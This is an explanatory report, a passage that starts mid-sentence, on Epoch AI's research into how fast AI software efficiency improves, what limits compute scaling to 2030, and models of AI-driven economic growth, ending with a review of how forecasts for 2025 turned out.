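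Conversely, a developer can have a model reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best, instead of training a larger one.

### How fast software improves

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho describes two ways of estimating software progress. One is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast the training compute they needed has fallen. There are usually only a few such models, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

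The other way is to choose an equation that relates capability to compute and release date, then fit it to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimate depends on whether the equation is right.

Ho took part in the 2024 and 2025 estimates below. Parker Whitfill and two colleagues made another, and so did the researcher Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
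|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The rise in the estimates from 3 to 6 to 10 is not good evidence that software progress has accelerated. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while Ho's guess covers all training. The ranges overlap almost completely, and other methods in the 2025 work gave 10 and 20 instead of 6. Ho also says that his guess might change from day to day.

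Whitfill's objection is more serious. One of Ho's papers assumed that software improves at a steady rate and is equally good at every company on a given date. But some companies have better algorithms and data than others. If those companies also use more or less compute than the rest, the calculation mixes up the effects of software and compute. Whitfill argued that software could be improving much faster than the paper's estimate, or as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

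He still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods and individual cases point to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The comparison implies progress of about two to five times a year. It avoids some of the statistical assumptions, but it depends on one benchmark and a few models from one company.

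### What the gains consist of

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different. Ho considers two explanations.

Better data is one source of software progress. Developers now filter their data heavily, spend billions of dollars on it, and often use one model to write training material for another. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Some of this gain is only apparent, because the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

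The other explanation is that some innovations help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained models with an older design, the LSTM, and with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating these trends to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

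Most of that gain came from switching to the Transformer and adopting the Chinchilla balance between parameters and data. The many smaller innovations added little. If this is right, much of the progress that researchers attributed to a stream of new ideas came from these two older ones, which helped more as developers used more compute.

The paper's own rate is 2.23 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, well below Ho's guess. The paper did not test post-training, and it took its figure for data improvements from other research. Its experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the main result depends on extrapolating the trends by five orders of magnitude. Scale alone also can't easily explain the past year, when Ho says capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more plausible explanation for that period.

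More recent evidence suggests that progress in pre-training has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predicted the company's own code after pre-training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. But faster growth in compute can also reduce error faster, so the rate of software progress can't be read directly from this finding.

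### Whether automated research would speed itself up

Software progress matters most if AI systems take over the research that produces it. Better software would then make the AI systems doing this research smarter or more numerous, and they would improve the software further. Some forecasters expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which this loop produces very fast progress without more chips.

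The usual models describe the loop with a number, r, the returns to software research. Doubling the total research effort ever spent multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of total effort requires twice as much work as the one before, but the AI works 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2^r times as long.

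If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and growth accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, the doublings take equal time. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Many of those estimates assume software progress of 3× a year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study the possible explosion, pointed out that this is too low if progress is faster. Ho says his figure of 10× a year would raise r several-fold. By the definition above, it would only about double r if nothing else changed, because going from 3× to 10× roughly doubles the number of efficiency doublings per year. Even doubling r would move many estimates from below 1 to above 1.

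Compute could hold the loop back in two ways. Researchers need chips for experiments, and many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones. Some models of the explosion include this limit. Ho has more recently argued that these models leave out training compute. If most past gains came from using a few innovations at larger scales, the estimates count progress from bigger training runs as the work of researchers. The true r would then be lower, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less.

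Davidson answered an earlier form of the compute argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Capable AI researchers could choose their experiments better and find methods that need less compute. More efficient software would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. This reply is good for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but weaker for ideas that only work at large scale. Ho adds that better data might drive an explosion without larger training runs, which is a gap in the bottleneck argument.

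Philip Trammell raised a different difficulty in July 2026. A company could run millions of AI researchers, but someone or something would still have to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises his view that this could limit progress even after AI has automated research. The usual models do not account for this limit. A million researchers who duplicate one another's work, or wait for one another's results, would produce less than a million times as much as one researcher.

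Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

There are already signs that AI helps with software development at the leading companies. Epoch measured the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed code that would normally take very high effort. The share rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This is consistent with a large speed-up in programming, but it doesn't measure r, because writing more code is different from finding better ways to train models. Ho and Whitfill have called for experiments to settle the matter. Ho suggests testing the effects of individual innovations at larger scales, and seeing what happens to software progress when researchers have too little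 compute.

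## Projecting limits to growth and economic effects

Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year forever, and Epoch has tried to work out what would stop this growth and when. It has also modelled how AI would affect the economy if the growth continues. This work extrapolates much further than Epoch's databases do, so its results depend more on assumptions.

### Training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out text too poor to train on and includes an upward adjustment because developers can use good text more than once.

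The largest known training datasets at the time had about 15 trillion tokens. If datasets grow 2.5 times a year, they will reach the full stock of 300 trillion tokens in about 3.3 years (ln 20 / ln 2.5), in late 2027. Villalobos and colleagues combined projections from past dataset growth and from compute growth, and gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

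The stock of text runs out sooner if developers train smaller models on more of it to reduce inference compute. At five times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of text to parameters, the stock lasts until 2027. At 100 times that ratio, it would have lasted only until 2025.

Epoch's 2022 paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, roughly half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The central forecast moved from 2024 to 2028.

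By 2025 Epoch had changed its answer again. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded that human text might run out by 2030 but that data would not, mainly because of reasoning training, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems to generate trillions of tokens of training data. Generating good data takes a lot of compute, so the supply of data then depends partly on the supply of compute. The method works best in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and it is less clear how well it works elsewhere.

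### Four limits on scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
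| Latency (delays in processing and communication) | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that training runs of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Power is the tightest constraint. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 megawatts. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise number formats to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch thought a single campus could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts, so the largest runs might have to use several sites. Power stations cost little compared with the chips they would supply, but new transmission lines in the US take about ten years.

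The training run would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips, about as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. The bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and the packaging step that joins it to the processors. Epoch assumed production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100% a year.

The range for data is so wide largely because it's unclear how many text tokens an image or a second of video is worth. Epoch's estimates ran from 2 to 290.

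Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train. Reaching 2×10^29 FLOP requires 400 times as much compute, which would take about 4.3 years if compute grows fourfold each year. That would be late 2029, so the projection is still on schedule if growth has continued at that rate.

In 2025, Epoch estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Training compute was growing four to five times a year, while total capacity was growing only 2.3 times a year. If those rates held and runs did not get longer, a single run would need all of the world's capacity sometime between 2030 and 2032, and training compute could then grow no faster than total capacity.

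### Moving data between chips

Adding chips speeds up training only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results. Splitting a model across more chips also gives each one smaller calculations. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but 3d² memory reads and writes. As d shrinks, the arithmetic falls faster than the data movement, so the chip spends more time waiting for data.

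Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that waiting for data to move starts to dominate at about 2×10^28 FLOP, assuming a three-month training run on the hardware available when it was published. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that point in early 2028.

Past this point training is inefficient but still possible. Latency sets a harder limit. A model trains in steps, each of which processes a batch of tokens and then adjusts the parameters, and a step can't begin until the one before it has finished. If a model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens, the steps fit into the available time only if:

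4 × layers × latency ≤ training time × batch size / 20N

The left side is the minimum length of a training step, because the chips exchange results about four times per layer. With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds per exchange, the minimum is 4.3 milliseconds. A model with 400 trillion parameters and batches of 4 million tokens needs two billion steps, and a three-month run leaves about 4 milliseconds for each. So this is roughly the largest model that can be trained in that time, and training it would take about 2×10^31 FLOP.

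Larger batches would help because they reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, further increases bring smaller gains. Epoch assumed that batches could grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. Research published days before its paper suggested faster growth, which would move the point where efficiency drops from 2×10^28 to 3×10^30 FLOP. Lower latency would also help, but it has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017.

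The projected run of 2×10^29 FLOP is ten times the lower of those two points. The 2030 study allowed for runs of up to nine months and batches of 60 million tokens, and its conclusion depends partly on such changes working.

### Whether the money will last

*AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would be trained with about 10^29 FLOP. Epoch again found no technical obstacle that would clearly stop growth before then, and named investment as the main uncertainty. The chips and buildings for such a training run would cost around $200 billion. Epoch thought this spending plausible because AI developers' revenue was growing about threefold a year.

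*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is more pessimistic. It projects that the largest training system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Investors would probably refuse to pay the $770 billion unless AI had become a huge commercial success. Without that money, compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

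Most of the difference in cost comes from the assumed growth rate. Epoch found that the hardware cost of the largest clusters had grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, while the post uses 2.35. Starting from $4.5 billion in 2024, six years of growth gives about $210 billion at the first rate and $760 billion at the second.

The post also raises two doubts about data. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token may need far more text than the Chinchilla balance of 20 tokens per parameter, perhaps 240 tokens per parameter in use. And reasoning training might mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. In one experiment, models with reasoning training did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many.

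That second doubt looks weaker now that models have nearly solved FrontierMath Tier 4. This is evidence against an early plateau, but it doesn't prove that reasoning training creates new abilities, because other parts of training improved too.

Investors are also still funding AI. Spending on AI data centres and equipment reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But growth continues until about 2028 in both Epoch's forecast and the post's, so evidence from 2026 can't show which is right.

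### The Direct Approach

Predicting when transformative AI will arrive also requires estimating how much compute it needs. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed using scaling laws to calculate an upper bound on that compute, a method Epoch calls the Direct Approach.

A model's excess error, the amount above the minimum E in the Chinchilla formula, measures the average difference per token between its text and human text. Each token provides an expert judge with a little evidence that a machine wrote the text. If the excess error halves, the judge has to read about twice as much to become confident. With the exponents from Epoch's refit, halving the excess error takes nearly 50 times as much compute.

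The next step is to choose a length of text, such as that of a scientific paper, and calculate the compute at which the judge could no longer tell the model's text from a person's. A model that writes papers indistinguishable from a scientist's should be able to do the scientist's work, at least in theory. Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* explains that this amount of compute is an upper bound, because a model can be very good at a task without imitating people, and other ways of reaching the same ability may need less compute.

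The argument assumes that scaling laws hold far beyond the models used to fit them, and that the chosen length captures what makes a job hard. Nobody knows the right length, and different choices give very different answers.

Epoch AI combined the upper bound on compute with projections of investment, chip prices and algorithms to calculate the probability of transformative AI in each year. Critics' main objection was that an upper bound is not a best guess, so the resulting dates could be too late. Epoch presented the model as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation would predict, which is a more modest claim than a forecast.

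### Explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked what would happen to the economy once AI could do most human work. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, about ten times the usual growth rate.

They gave three arguments that this could happen. An economy today can invest in more machines but not in more workers. If AI can replace workers, higher output pays for more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further. In their model, this loop accelerates if the returns to research and the returns to capital add up to more than 1. One US estimate of the returns to research is 0.32, so the returns to capital would have to exceed 0.68. Doubling all the machines and AI workers would then have to raise output by more than about 60%.

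Growth could also explode without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap. Using one estimate of how much computation the brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the hardware to replace a worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then grow by 30% a year. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips would reduce the required investment over time.

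The last argument needs only partial automation. In one example, AI does an unlimited amount of work on 90% of tasks while people do the rest, and output rises 100-fold. An economy growing at 30% a year takes almost 18 years to grow that much, so the automation would have to happen in less time.

They considered nine objections to these arguments. Land and energy will eventually run short, but by their estimate the Earth has room for about 100 times as much built-up land as it has now and receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use. Regulation could prevent explosive growth only if most of the world kept it up for decades. Automation might also be slow, especially for physical work, and a 10,000-fold increase in output spread over 80 years is only about 12% growth a year. They rated each of these objections "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

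Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even. That is less confident than the individual ratings might suggest, partly because nobody has tested growth models at anything like these rates.

Economists often emphasise Baumol effects, in which the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a 2018 model by Aghion and colleagues in which growth stays limited even with nearly complete automation. Erdil and Besiroglu's own third argument includes such bottlenecks, but its result depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. They took their range of estimates for this substitutability from studies of labour and capital, which may be a poor guide to an economy run mostly by AI.

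### The GATE model

*GATE* (2025) simulates AI's economic effects in a model that anyone can run online. The model has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change the assumptions, including how severe the bottlenecks between tasks are and how much effective compute full automation requires.

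In this kind of simulation, an imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the value of future consumption. By default, the planner knows in advance that the investments will pay off, and the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than 10% of world output. Real investment is far lower. Investors may be underestimating AI, but they also face uncertainty and competition that the planner doesn't. Optional settings account for uncertainty about automation and for research benefits that investors can't capture.

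An economist would question several of GATE's simplifications. The list of tasks is fixed, although past automation created new kinds of work. Displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good. The model has no technological progress outside AI, and people in it don't choose between work and leisure. Epoch acknowledges these limits and also warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly near full automation, when the simulated economy stops training new models because no human tasks remain to automate. GATE is therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting growth in a particular year.

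### Broad automation or research

Many AI company leaders expect AI's largest benefits to come from research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that AI's effect on science may surpass everything else. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagreed in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, shortly before they left for Mechanize.

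American labour productivity rose about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI researchers attributed only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development, and about half to investment in equipment and buildings. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth much more than automating research.

They also argued that research is hard to automate. Of 14 tasks in an official description of medical scientists' work, they judged that six needed only abstract reasoning, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other eight required work such as handling samples or directing studies. They argued that by the time AI could do all of these tasks, it could do most other jobs too.

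The case for expecting research automation to speed up growth is that research's past contribution is a poor guide to its future one. Research contributed little partly because few people do it, and AI could multiply the number of researchers without the need for robots. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research first, and the resulting superintelligence then works out how to build robots as capable as people. Most economists who study AI leave this possibility out of their models. Erdil and Barnett thought a shortage of compute for experiments would probably stop the process early.

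The argument about ordinary jobs is stronger for medicine than for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. The official task descriptions are too coarse to measure how much AI research AI can already do, so Epoch AI proposed a more detailed list in June 2026. AI is also spreading through ordinary work. In an Epoch survey from August 2026, one in five American workers said that AI now did tasks they used to give to other people.

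### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

In January 2026, Epoch AI checked how well 421 people had predicted AI progress in 2025. The forecasts came from a survey by the website AI Digest. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Late 2024 | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
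| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from cybersecurity, but predictions about the wider world were worse. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They also expected about half the revenue the companies went on to earn. Part of this error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. Starting from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecast of threefold annual growth would have given $19 billion, which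 was still far too low.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the group's forecast, but that AI sped up AI research less than predicted.

People who expected machines to outperform workers by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people with long timelines also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that the scores mean much for real work. A year of benchmark results can't show whose timeline is right.
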